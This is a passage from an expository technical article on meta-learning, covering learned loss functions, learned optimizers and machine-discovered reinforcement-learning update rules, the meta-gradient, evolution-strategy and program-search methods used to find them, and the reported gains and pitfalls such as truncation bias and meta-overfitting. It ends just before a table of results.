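# Meta-learned objectives and machine-discovered learning rules

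## Two loops of learning and what each one optimizes

People usually decide how a machine-learning system learns from data or experience. They choose the measure of error, the procedure that reduces it and, for systems that act, the rule that turns experience into changed behaviour. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a second learning process sets some of these things instead. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take in their own weights and predict changes to them. A prominent recent example is DiscoRL, a rule for training agents in games and other simulated environments, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. Experts arrived at most such rules by trial and error and wrote them as equations. The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025),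 explains that DiscoRL is instead a neural network, and that an automated process set its weights from the experience of many agents in many environments.

### Ordinary training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, usually written θ. Training needs a loss function, which takes the network's outputs and returns one number that is lower when the outputs are better. A network that predicts house prices could use the squared difference between the predicted and actual prices. Networks that sort images into classes commonly use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

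The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient and α is the step size, also called the learning rate. The optimizer is the part of the program that turns gradients into parameter changes, and the formula above is the simplest one. A common variant adds momentum, so that each step carries over a fraction of the previous step. Adam, another widely used optimizer, adapts the step size for each parameter separately, but it still has a global learning rate to tune, as Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*.

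### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It has no correct answers to compare its actions with. Its policy maps what it observes to what it does, often by assigning a probability to each possible action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained agents on video games, with the screen image as the observation and the change in game score as the reward.

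Training looks for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. A value function gives the expected return from a given situation under a given policy. An action-value function, Q, gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that situation and then following the policy. Subtracting the value from Q gives the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average.

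The agent has to estimate these values. Waiting for the end of each game would be slow, so many methods bootstrap, meaning they use the agent's estimate for the next situation as part of the target for the current one. In the Atari work, the target for Q was r + γ · max Q(next situation), where the maximum is over the next actions. This target changes as the network learns, which Mnih and colleagues contrast with supervised learning, where the targets are fixed before learning begins.

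Two hand-designed update rules will come up often. Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a network to match bootstrapped targets for Q and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Moving an action's probability in the favored direction beyond a narrow band around its old value does not improve PPO's objective any further.

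Schulman and colleagues chose that band by experiment. They trained agents with eleven versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, three runs per task, and averaged the scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version that limits changes to 20 percent either way scored 0.82, and the version with no limit scored −0.39. When a team trains many agents, compares the outcomes and keeps the better rule, it is carrying out a second level of learning by hand.

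### The outer loop

The inner loop is ordinary training, in which a given loss, optimizer or update rule changes a model or agent. The outer loop changes that loss, optimizer or update rule according to how well the inner training turned out. Let η stand for the quantities the outer loop adjusts, the meta-parameters, and M for the score it tries to improve, the meta-objective. The problem then reads:

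choose η to minimize M(θ*(η)), where θ*(η) is what inner training with η produces

If M is something to maximize, such as an agent's total reward, the formula minimizes −M instead. The problem is called bilevel because one optimization sits inside another. When there are several training tasks, M is a sum or average over them. Hospedales and colleagues stress that the two levels are asymmetric, since inner training depends on η but cannot change η while it runs. In the PPO comparison, η was the form of the objective and the width of the band, and M was the average score. The same formula applies whether the outer loop searches for a better η with gradients, evolution or a language model that proposes code.

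η can represent quite different things. A learned loss may be a small network that takes a prediction and the correct label and returns a number, which ordinary gradient descent then reduces. A learned optimizer keeps the loss unchanged and replaces the formula that turns gradients into steps. In reinforcement learning, the outer loop can go further and learn a whole update rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) considers whether such a search could find alternatives to concepts as basic as the value function. Projects differ in how much they count as "the rule". *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, keeps the policy's architecture, the optimizer and the training loop fixed, and treats each different update rule as a different algorithm.

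η can also parameterize the reward function. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adjusts these parameters between rounds of the agent's training. The training data can be η too. In dataset distillation, which Hospedales and colleagues include in their survey, the outer loop adjusts the pixels of a handful of artificial training images until a network trained on them for a few steps does well on real images.

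In each of these cases, the score comes from something other than what is being learned. The distilled images may not look like anything recognizable, but the real images used to test the network stay the same. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (2019) describes the outer score as a metric "which we care about". *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), by Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, more carefully treats the error on held-out validation data as a proxy for the error on new data generally. The second description is the better guide because the meta-objective is a measurement that people chose, and it can miss what they wanted just as a loss can.

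The second level is useful when M cannot serve as the inner loss. M may have no usable gradient, or it may measure something about the whole course of training, such as how fast a model learns or how well it handles mislabelled examples, which cannot be computed at a single step. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) adds that the inner loss has to work with whatever observations are available when the system is in use, while the outer loss can also use extra supervision that exists only during the search.

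Hand-designed systems show the same gap between training signal and score. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, because the scale of scores varies greatly between games, and then evaluated the agents on the unmodified games. They noted the drawback that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

An outer loop discovers a rule on a set of tasks called meta-training tasks, and researchers then test the rule on unseen tasks, called meta-test tasks. Meta-overfitting occurs when a rule does well on the meta-training tasks but worse on the meta-test tasks. Hospedales and colleagues call this relatively common, especially when there are few meta-training tasks.

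### A worked example

Take a model with a single parameter θ, which starts at 0. Its designers want θ = 3. Inner training does not use that number; it uses a learned loss,

L(θ) = ½(θ − φ)²

which has its minimum at θ = φ. The one meta-parameter is φ. The slope of this loss is θ − φ, and the inner loop takes one gradient step of size 0.5. Starting from 0, the new parameter is

θ′ = 0 − 0.5 · (0 − φ) = φ/2

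so one step covers half the distance to φ. The designers' wish enters only through the meta-objective, M = ½(θ′ − 3)².

Let φ begin at 1. The inner step brings θ′ to 0.5, and M is 3.125. The outer loop now needs the meta-gradient, the derivative of M with respect to φ, taken through the inner step. By the chain rule this is the effect of θ′ on M times the effect of φ on θ′:

dM/dφ = (θ′ − 3) · ½ = (−2.5) · ½ = −1.25

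The meta-gradient is negative, so increasing φ lowers M. With an outer step size of 1, φ goes from 1 to 2.25 and then to about 3.19. It keeps rising past 3 because at φ = 3 the inner step would reach only 1.5 and the meta-gradient would still be −0.75. The outer loop settles at φ = 6, where the inner step, which goes halfway to φ, lands on 3 and M is zero. *Online Loss Function Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same chain rule to real networks, with a small neural network as the inner loss and a standard loss such as cross-entropy as the meta-objective.

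The outer loop has fully met its own objective, but the learned loss works as the designers intended only under the conditions in which the outer loop found it. Its minimum is at 6, a value nobody wanted. Training with this loss for longer would move θ from 3 to 4.5, then to 5.25, and to 5.99 by the tenth step. M would then be 4.48, against 4.5 for an untrained model. Changing the starting point or the step size also does damage. From θ = 2, the single step lands on 4, which is no nearer to 3, and a step size of 1 takes θ straight to 6.

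The number 6 comes from the short inner run. Franceschi and colleagues distinguish the exact bilevel problem, where inner training reaches the minimum of its loss, from the approximate one, where it takes a set number of steps T. They prove that solutions of the approximate problem converge to those of the exact problem as T grows, under conditions that include a single minimum of the inner loss for each setting of the meta-parameters. The example meets that condition. Its best φ is 3/(1 − 0.5ᵀ), which is 6 for one step, 4 for two and 3.003 for ten, so the learned target approaches the designers' target as the inner run gets longer. This guarantee doesn't hold when the inner loss has several minima, because training may end in one that scores badly on M.

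Every outer update needs at least part of an inner training run, so long inner runs take a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues studied what happens when researchers save compute by judging a learning rate on its results after a short stretch of training. Even with a 100-step horizon, the outer loop selected learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. Small steps reduce the effect of gradient noise, which lowers the loss right away, but they make slow progress in directions where the loss slopes gently. The example has the opposite error, since its learned loss makes updates that are too strong, but in both cases the outer loop optimized for results at a much earlier point in inner training than the one that matters in use.

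Moving the target φ from 3 to 6 doubles the gradient at the starting point, which for the first step is the same as doubling the step size. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (2022) reports this effect in learned losses. When the base learning rate was rather small, the learned loss compensated for it and beat the hand-written loss by an artificially large margin. The learned losses kept an advantage with a well-tuned learning rate, so hidden tuning of the step size was not the main source of their gains.

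One remedy is to keep running the outer loop during training. Raymond and colleagues update the learned loss after each inner step, so that it can change as the model does. In the example, once θ has reached 3, the best φ for the next step is also 3. An outer loop that updated φ quickly enough would lower it from 6 to 3, and θ would stay at 3. The learned target then changes at every step, while the meta-objective that determines those changes keeps its fixed target of 3.

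Can a system that learns its own objective go beyond the target its designers set, or does the fixed target only move from the loss to the meta-objective? The answer matters for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because it determines where a mistake in the designers' target would be and whether anyone could still correct it there.

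## Searching for a learning rule: gradients, evolution and program search

In the one-parameter example, a single derivative showed which way φ should move. But a learned update rule can have hundreds of thousands of meta-parameters, and the training it controls can run for tens of thousands of steps. The outer loop can calculate the meta-gradient through the inner steps, estimate it by trying random variations of the rule, or search among programs without gradients. These methods differ in how much computation they need, which rules they can find, and whether a person can read the resulting rule.

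### Meta-gradients

To calculate a meta-gradient, the software runs K inner steps, scores the result with M and applies the chain rule to everything in between. With plain gradient descent, each inner step is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α · ∇L(θₖ, η)

Let Zₖ be the derivative of θₖ with respect to η. It gives the amount by which each parameter would have shifted by step k if η had been slightly different. Differentiating the inner step gives

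Zₖ₊₁ = (I − αHₖ) · Zₖ − αCₖ

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₖ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ) and Cₖ is the derivative of ∇L with respect to η. The first term carries forward the effect that η had on earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current step. After the last step, the meta-gradient is the slope of M times the accumulated Z:

dM/dη = ∇M(θ) · Z

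In the earlier example H is 1, C is −1 and α is 0.5, so Z is 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The longer the run, the more closely the final θ follows a change in φ.

Software can compute this in two directions. Forward mode updates Z alongside training and needs no record of past steps, but the computation grows with the number of meta-parameters. It suited Wu and colleagues, who were tuning only a learning rate and momentum. Reverse mode starts from M and works back through the steps. It can handle a whole neural network of meta-parameters with computation comparable to that of the training run, but it needs the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows in proportion to K. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, point out that a single training step of a large model typically already fills the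 chip's memory. Gradient checkpointing, a common way to save memory, stores only the parameters and optimizer state at each step and recomputes the rest on the way back.

Even so, researchers usually truncate the calculation, differentiating through a window of steps much shorter than the full run. This favors rules that help early, because the gradient omits any benefit beyond the window. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this bias on an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters and noisy gradients. A schedule of learning rates and momentum optimized for the result after 250 steps reached an expected loss of 4.25. A schedule that always minimized the loss at the very next step ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from a well-chosen fixed setting. Without the noise, the two schedules coincided. In a second experiment, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits for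 20,000 steps. The training loss was over a thousand times higher with a schedule tuned for the first 100 steps than with one tuned for the full run, although the difference in classification errors was less drastic.

The window also affects which kinds of rule the outer loop can find. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) extended Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a neural network that replaces a hand-written reinforcement-learning update. They gave it two extra inputs, the length of the training run and the fraction completed, so that it could encourage exploration early and consolidate later. Truncated meta-gradients failed to produce a rule that used this information, but evolution, which scored each rule on the agent's return at the end of training, succeeded.

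*Bootstrapped meta-gradients* look further ahead without a longer window. After K inner steps, the learned rule runs for some more steps, and the outer loop adjusts η so that K steps end closer to the resulting parameters, which it treats as a fixed target. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) specifies that the outer loop never differentiates through this target, so the extra steps need no extra backpropagation. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes the effect as reaching the target policy in fewer inner steps. But when the target comes from the rule still being learned, the outer loop mainly learns to speed up progress that the current rule would have made anyway.

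Longer windows create a different problem because the recursion multiplies Z by a new matrix at every step. If those matrices keep stretching some direction, the derivative grows exponentially, and if they keep shrinking it, the influence of early steps disappears. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) illustrates the exponential growth with a point that a simple rule repeatedly stretches and folds back onto an interval. The point's long-run average position has an exact formula, so its true slope with respect to the rule's settings is known. The slope from backpropagation diverged as the run got longer, while an estimate from comparing slightly different settings slowly converged on the right value.

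Reinforcement learning adds another source of error because the agent's policy determines the data it learns from. Changing η alters the early policies, which changes the experience used in later updates. A correct meta-gradient needs an extra term for this effect, but most methods omit it. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) found that including the term led to better solutions but made the estimate noisier, and that the noise grows with the amount of data in each inner update. They concluded that no estimator they tried was good enough to train complex meta-parametrizations over long runs. DiscoRL nevertheless relied on meta-gradients, and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a system that handled hundreds of agents in parallel. Averaging over many agents is one way to handle noisy estimates, but it takes a lot of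 compute.

### Mixed-mode differentiation

DiscoRL's developers kept that compute manageable partly with MixFlow-MG, a method from Kemaev and colleagues. Working backward through the inner steps requires many products of a vector with the Hessian. Standard programs compute these by applying reverse mode to a calculation that already used reverse mode, and they store the intermediate results of both. Because the Hessian is symmetric, multiplying it by a vector from the left or from the right gives the same numbers. Multiplying from the right allows forward mode on the outside and reverse mode on the inside, which avoids storing one of the two sets of results. MixFlow-MG rewrites the inner update so that the software can use this order. The change takes a few lines of code and leaves the meta-gradient exactly the same.

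Kemaev and colleagues tested MixFlow-MG on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters. The meta-parameters were learning rates for individual parameters, the starting weights of the model, or weights for individual training examples. In 80 percent of the configurations, memory for intermediate results fell by about 75 percent, and the largest savings exceeded 90 percent. Each outer update took up to 25 percent less time, with a median saving of 12 percent. Part of the gain came from storing the inner gradients for reuse, a separate improvement that they enabled for MixFlow-MG but not for the baseline.

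These percentages exclude the saved copies of parameters and optimizer state, which still accumulate with every inner step. The main tests used only two, four or eight inner steps. The method frees memory for bigger models or longer windows, but it doesn't change the truncation bias for a given window.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the meta-gradient from scores alone. The outer loop draws a random perturbation ε of the meta-parameters, each component with standard deviation σ, and runs inner training twice, once with η + ε and once with η − ε. If the first run scores better, η moves toward ε, and if the second does, it moves the other way. Averaged over P such pairs, the estimate is

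g = 1/(2Pσ²) · Σ εᵢ · [M(η + εᵢ) − M(η − εᵢ)]

In the earlier example with φ = 1 and ε = σ = 0.1, the two scores are 3.00125 and 3.25125. The formula gives 0.1 · (−0.25)/0.02 = −1.25, the same as the chain rule. With many meta-parameters, each pair gives information about only one random direction, so the outer loop needs many pairs. Pairing opposite perturbations greatly reduces the noise in the average.

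This procedure treats each training run as a black box. Memory doesn't grow with the number of steps, the runs can take place on separate machines, and M doesn't need a usable gradient, so it can be a measure such as the percentage of correct answers. ES follows the gradient of M's average over the neighborhood of η. Averaging smooths out the sharp jumps in M that long training runs produce, which make exact derivatives useless.

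Comparisons can be misleading when tasks have very different score scales. Jackson and colleagues therefore tested both candidates in a pair on the same randomly chosen task and recorded only which did better, so tasks with large scores had no more influence than others.

Full training runs take a lot of compute, but cutting them short reintroduces the bias towards early results. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) correct for this in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*. Each inner run continues from one segment to the next with a fresh perturbation, and the outer loop multiplies each segment's score by the sum of all the perturbations so far, so a change that helps much later still receives credit. They used segments of 10 or 100 steps to tune a learning-rate schedule for a 5,000-step run. Ordinary ES found a poor schedule,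 while the persistent version found a good one for both training loss and validation accuracy.

The main weakness of ES is that it scales poorly with the number of meta-parameters. In d dimensions, a random direction lines up with the gradient only to a degree of about 1/√d, and Yom shows that for a locally quadratic loss the best possible gain per step shrinks as 1/d. Vuorio and colleagues also say that the number of samples needed grows linearly with the number of parameters. This makes ES unattractive for very large learned rules, but it can still handle moderate ones. Jackson and colleagues used it for LPG, a network with about 200,000 parameters according to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

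### Searching among programs

Meta-gradients and ES tune the parameters of a learning rule whose form people have fixed, whereas program search changes the form itself. If the fixed form is a neural network, it can approximate a wide range of functions of its inputs, but it cannot use an input that its designers left out, and its weights are hard to interpret.

Symbolic search represents a formula as a tree, with operations such as multiplication at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. It starts with a population of trees. Mutation alters a node, crossover swaps parts of two trees, and selection keeps the candidates that scored best in inner training. People can read the resulting formula if it is short. The search can only combine the operations and variables that people supply, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with their size.

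Program search also wastes many trials. Goldie and colleagues cite the search that produced the optimizer Lion, which used 30,000 evaluations in a single run even though it started from hand-designed optimizers. In reinforcement learning, every evaluation means training an agent in a simulator. Graphics processors can speed up ES by running many copies of one program with different numbers, but they can't do this for candidate trees because each tree is a different program. Symbolic distillation needs less computation. It first trains a neural network as the learning rule, then searches for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs, so checking a candidate formula requires no agent.

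A language model can replace random mutation. Given the code of an existing algorithm and the scores of earlier attempts, it writes a new version, which the system tests by inner training. The code can contain loops, stored variables and schedules that no one listed beforehand. Because the proposals draw on published algorithms, such searches usually test tens of candidates instead of thousands. The language model also writes plain-text explanations of its proposals. But it needs a good algorithm to start from, and its proposals may contain errors or stay close to that starting point.

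*RLDiscover* (2026) combined language-model edits with evolutionary selection, starting from the hand-designed algorithms PPO, DQN and SAC. Some of the evolved programs completed tasks on which the original implementation failed. Independent searches found similar mechanisms, such as value targets that change during training, and some of these transferred to other tasks. To save compute, the system concentrates training on promising candidates. If it judges promise by early results, this could again favor rules that improve performance quickly.

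### Comparing the methods

Most papers on learned algorithms compare their result with a hand-designed one, but don't show whether another search method would have done better. Goldie and colleagues compared search methods for reinforcement learning. They trained neural networks as learning rules, using meta-gradients for Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and mostly evolution strategies (ES) for the others. They then distilled these networks into networks of the same size, networks with layers half as wide, and formulas. They also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to propose code, using a search procedure based on an earlier system, DiscoPOP. They left out direct symbolic search because it required too much compute.

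The methods had to produce different parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces the part of PPO that discourages large policy changes, and LPG replaces the update for both the policy and the agent's predictions. OPEN is a learned optimizer with 20 inputs, including how far training has progressed and how inactive neurons are. A simpler optimizer uses only information about parameters, gradients and momentum. LPG was meta-trained in small grid worlds, and the others on either a simulated four-legged robot or a set of simplified Atari games. The unseen test tasks included other robots and a survival game.

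For LPO, the language model's proposals scored worst on the meta-training tasks and best on unseen ones. They closely resembled PPO, which already works on many tasks. The language model also produced the best version of the simple optimizer, but it failed badly on the feed-forward version of OPEN. Many of its programs caused errors, and it could not make good use of the extra inputs even when told what they meant. On a version of OPEN with internal memory, it started from Adam and its best proposal was nearly the same, yet this proposal beat the neural network on unseen tasks. Goldie and colleagues attribute the network's worse performance to meta-overfitting. They could not use the language model for LPG because they had no suitable published formula to start from.

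These results make the language model look somewhat better than it should, because its optimizers had a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, including the test environments, while the neural networks had no such tuning.

Distilling a network into another of the same size often improved results on unseen tasks a little and needed no further experience from the environments. It could not rescue a bad rule, and it failed for the version of OPEN with memory, which has to work over an entire training run. The overall ratings were as follows, with interpretability a subjective judgement:

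| Method | Environment samples | Meta-training time | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained directly | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distillation, same size | No extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distillation, smaller network | No extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Distillation into a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposals | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

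Formulas received only a medium rating for interpretability because the search tends to fill them with constants that obscure what they do. They also rarely did better on unseen tasks, contrary to an earlier suggestion that simple formulas should generalize well.

Goldie and colleagues recommend using a language model rather than distilling a formula when the rule has few, easily understood inputs, a good algorithm exists to start from, and researchers can tune settings in the environment where they will use the rule. They advise trying same-size distillation on networks without memory or with short runs, since it takes few resources. For a rule with many inputs, they consider training a neural network practically the only option, so the most complex rules are the hardest to inspect.

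Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each rule only once and did not tune the outer loop's settings, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their conclusions about language models are based on o3-mini, a model from early 2025, and they expect their advice to need revision as the search methods improve.

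## Learned loss functions in supervised learning

Supervised learning trains a model on examples with known correct answers. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Designers mostly judge a classifier by its accuracy on new examples. They cannot train on accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no classifications, so the slope of accuracy is zero almost everywhere.

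Cross-entropy is a stand-in for accuracy, and lowering it does not always improve accuracy. Suppose a network that sorts images into two classes gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.6. Raising this to 0.99 lowers the loss for that image from 0.51 to 0.01, but the image was already classified correctly, and the network may achieve the lower loss by memorizing details of the image.

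A learned loss can improve results even when the usual training loss is also the evaluation metric. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, which introduced the EvoMAL search method, gives an example from regression. On a dataset of Californian house prices, models trained with squared error had a squared error of 0.233 on unseen data, compared with 0.172 for models trained with a learned loss. Training reduces error on one set of examples, but the model is evaluated on another, and an outer loop can account for this by scoring models on held-out data. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (2023) tests this on two small regression datasets. When the outer loop scored the model on training examples, the training error quickly approached zero. Scoring on held-out examples left a higher training error but gave a lower test error.

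### Losses as small neural networks

In *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) used a neural network as the loss function. Their method, ML³, uses meta-gradients to train this network, which has two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The meta-objective is a standard loss such as squared error. Updating the loss network after every inner step worked better than updating it after several.

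One study meta-trained a loss function on a single task and tested it on unseen tasks, ten on fitting sine curves and four on telling two kinds of digit apart. Models learned better with it than with the standard loss. Both losses used the same learning rate, 0.001, so some of the advantage may come from the learned loss producing larger update steps.

Bechtle and colleagues got a more distinctive result by giving the outer loop information that the inner loop lacked. The model in this test was sin(ωx), with the frequency ω as its only parameter. Gradient descent on the squared error between the predicted and true curves easily gets stuck at a wrong frequency. They therefore used the distance from ω to the true frequency as the meta-objective, while the loss network still received only the predicted and true values of the curve. The learned loss had a single valley that led to the right frequency.

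Another experiment applied the same idea to two simulated robot arms, where the model had to predict the forces needed for a movement. The outer loop used the arms' true inertia from the simulator, and the resulting loss beat squared error on both arms. Without the inertia, the learned loss did worst of all on one arm and only matched squared error in the end on the other. The benefit came mainly from including the inertia in the meta-objective.

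### Losses as formulas

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, searched for a formula instead of a network, using the tree-based genetic search described earlier. The trees combined the label, the prediction and the numbers 1 and −1 with arithmetic, logarithms, squares and square roots. To score a candidate, they trained a small network with it for 2,000 steps on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One run of the search found a loss that they named Baikal, because its plot resembles the bed of the lake:

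L = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ/pᵢ − log pᵢ)

The sum runs over the n classes, pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy in the same notation is −(1/n) · Σ yᵢ log pᵢ, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Baikal has a −log pᵢ term for every class, and each term grows without limit as its class's probability approaches zero.

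With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, Baikal is proportional to

1/p − log p − log(1 − p)

Its slope is zero where 2p² = 1, so the minimum is at p ≈ 0.71, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling until p = 1.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Baikal (without the factor 1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 12.41 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 4.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.39 |
| 0.71 | 0.34 | 2.99 |
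| 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.63 |

Under Baikal, a correct answer given with 99 percent confidence has a higher loss than a wrong answer that gave the correct class a 30 percent probability. Training therefore pushes the network away from near-certainty. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen attribute the gain to regularization, which limits overfitting. In support of this, Baikal's lead over cross-entropy grew as they shrank the training set. The outputs of a network trained with a tuned version of Baikal also closely resembled those from an existing method that penalizes confident predictions.

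The restraint is stronger with more classes. For ten classes, the same calculation puts the minimum at 1/√10, so a network that fully minimized Baikal would assign about 32 percent to the correct digit and about 8 percent to each other digit. The correct digit still gets the highest value, which is all that accuracy requires, but these values can't be read as probabilities of being right. The outer loop scored only accuracy, so the search did not select for meaningful probabilities.

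Average accuracy on MNIST was 98.99 percent with cross-entropy, 99.33 with Baikal and 99.47 after a second search tuned Baikal's coefficients. With a different network, Baikal also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The lead was largest in short training runs.

Tree search was slow because a small change to a tree can produce a very different or useless function. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's next method, TaylorGLO, fixed the form of the loss as a third-degree polynomial in the label and the prediction, leaving an evolution strategy only eight numbers to adjust (*Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, 2020). On MNIST, the search took 448 short training runs, compared with 11,120 for the earlier method, and accuracy reached 99.51 percent. The search again produced curves that rise near p = 1, this time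 with a minimum near 0.8.

### What the learned losses do

This shape resembles label smoothing, a standard technique that sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020) points out that if TaylorGLO can represent a loss, it can also represent the label-smoothed versions of that loss. The search can therefore find label smoothing without anyone adding it separately.

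Discouraging confidence can't be the whole explanation for why learned losses succeed, because other successful losses have a different shape. EvoMAL uses genetic search to find a loss formula and gradient descent to set its coefficients. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* sorts its classification losses into close relatives of cross-entropy, losses that discourage confidence as Baikal does, and losses that concentrate on hard examples. One loss in the third group, without its coefficients, is ((y − p)/p)⁴. For the correct class, this gives 0.00015 at p = 0.9 and 6,561 at p = 0.1, so confident correct answers have almost no effect on training and confident mistakes dominate it.

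Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also found that a network trained with TaylorGLO reached a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Many researchers associate flatness with good results on new data. The EvoMAL experiments reproduced the finding on the same architecture, AllCNN-C. On AlexNet, the learned losses led to sharper regions in some cases but still improved accuracy.

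### How large the gains are

The early gains depended heavily on the baseline. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen reported that TaylorGLO raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on AllCNN-C, from 89.7 to 92.7, and by 2.6 points on AlexNet. It gave no significant improvement on Wide ResNet 28-5, a stronger network. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* tested TaylorGLO again in 2022, after tuning the learning rate and training length for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy alone then reached 92.4 percent on AllCNN-C, and TaylorGLO added 0.3 points there and about half a point on AlexNet.

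EvoMAL did somewhat better under these conditions, gaining 0.6 points on AllCNN-C and 1.3 on ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 search took 54 hours on one GPU. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, every learned loss did worse than cross-entropy with one of the two architectures.

More recent results look larger but raise the same doubt. In *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, Meng and Pei (2026) learned a loss without any real data. They generated artificial pairs of labels and predicted probabilities, then used an evolutionary search that rewarded a small loss network for returning higher values when the correct class had a lower probability. This favors losses that, unlike Baikal, keep falling as the correct class's probability rises. With the learned loss in place of cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 accuracy went from 87.6 to 91.1 percent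 on ResNet8 and from 92.5 to 93.9 percent on ResNet32. A 2025 method from the same group reached 90.4 and 93.0 percent.

Correct ordering can't account for this gain, because cross-entropy already orders every such pair correctly. Multiplying a correctly ordered loss by a constant above 1 also improves the search score, which may matter because such scaling acts much like a higher learning rate in training. Meng and Pei used the same initial learning rate, 0.01, for both losses, so their comparison does not separate the effect of a better shape from that of an effectively higher learning rate. A version of the loss that they trained with gradient descent also ordered the artificial pairs well but scored slightly below cross-entropy on ResNet32.

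### Learning without labels

All these losses still need the correct answers during inner training. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) used no labels in the inner loop. Unsupervised methods try to turn raw data into a representation, a list of numbers that makes later tasks easier, usually by minimizing a hand-written objective such as the error in reconstructing an image. Metz and colleagues trained one such model, a variational autoencoder, and regularly tested how well a classifier could use its representations. The model's objective improved throughout, but classification accuracy fell sharply late in training.

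Their alternative has no inner loss. A small network attached to each neuron takes the neuron's activity and signals from the layer above and produces the quantities that determine the weight changes. These networks share their meta-parameters, so the rule can be used in a model of any size. The outer loop scores the rule by fitting a linear predictor of the labels to the representations of a few labelled examples, then testing it on others. People's choice of what counts as a useful representation therefore affects the inner loop only through the rule.

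Meta-training took about eight days on 512 machines. It used small images with their pixels shuffled so that the rule could not rely on pixel positions. On two unseen image datasets, with ten labelled examples per class, the rule led to better classification than either the autoencoder or ordinary supervised training on the same examples. It also worked in networks with 11 layers or 10,000 neurons per layer, although meta-training used at most five layers and 512 neurons per layer. It could even train networks whose neurons only switch on or off, so their outputs give gradient descent no useful slope.

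The rule transferred less well from images to text. After 30 hours of meta-training on images, it improved film review classification by almost 10 percent over an untrained network. After 200 hours it performed poorly on reviews, but tests on unseen image datasets alone would not have revealed this meta-overfitting, because its scores there were still improving.

### When a learned loss does not carry over

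Supervised losses have a similar problem between image datasets. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* took losses learned on CIFAR-10 and used them on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture. For each method and architecture, the test used only the best loss from five searches. The error rates, in percent, were:

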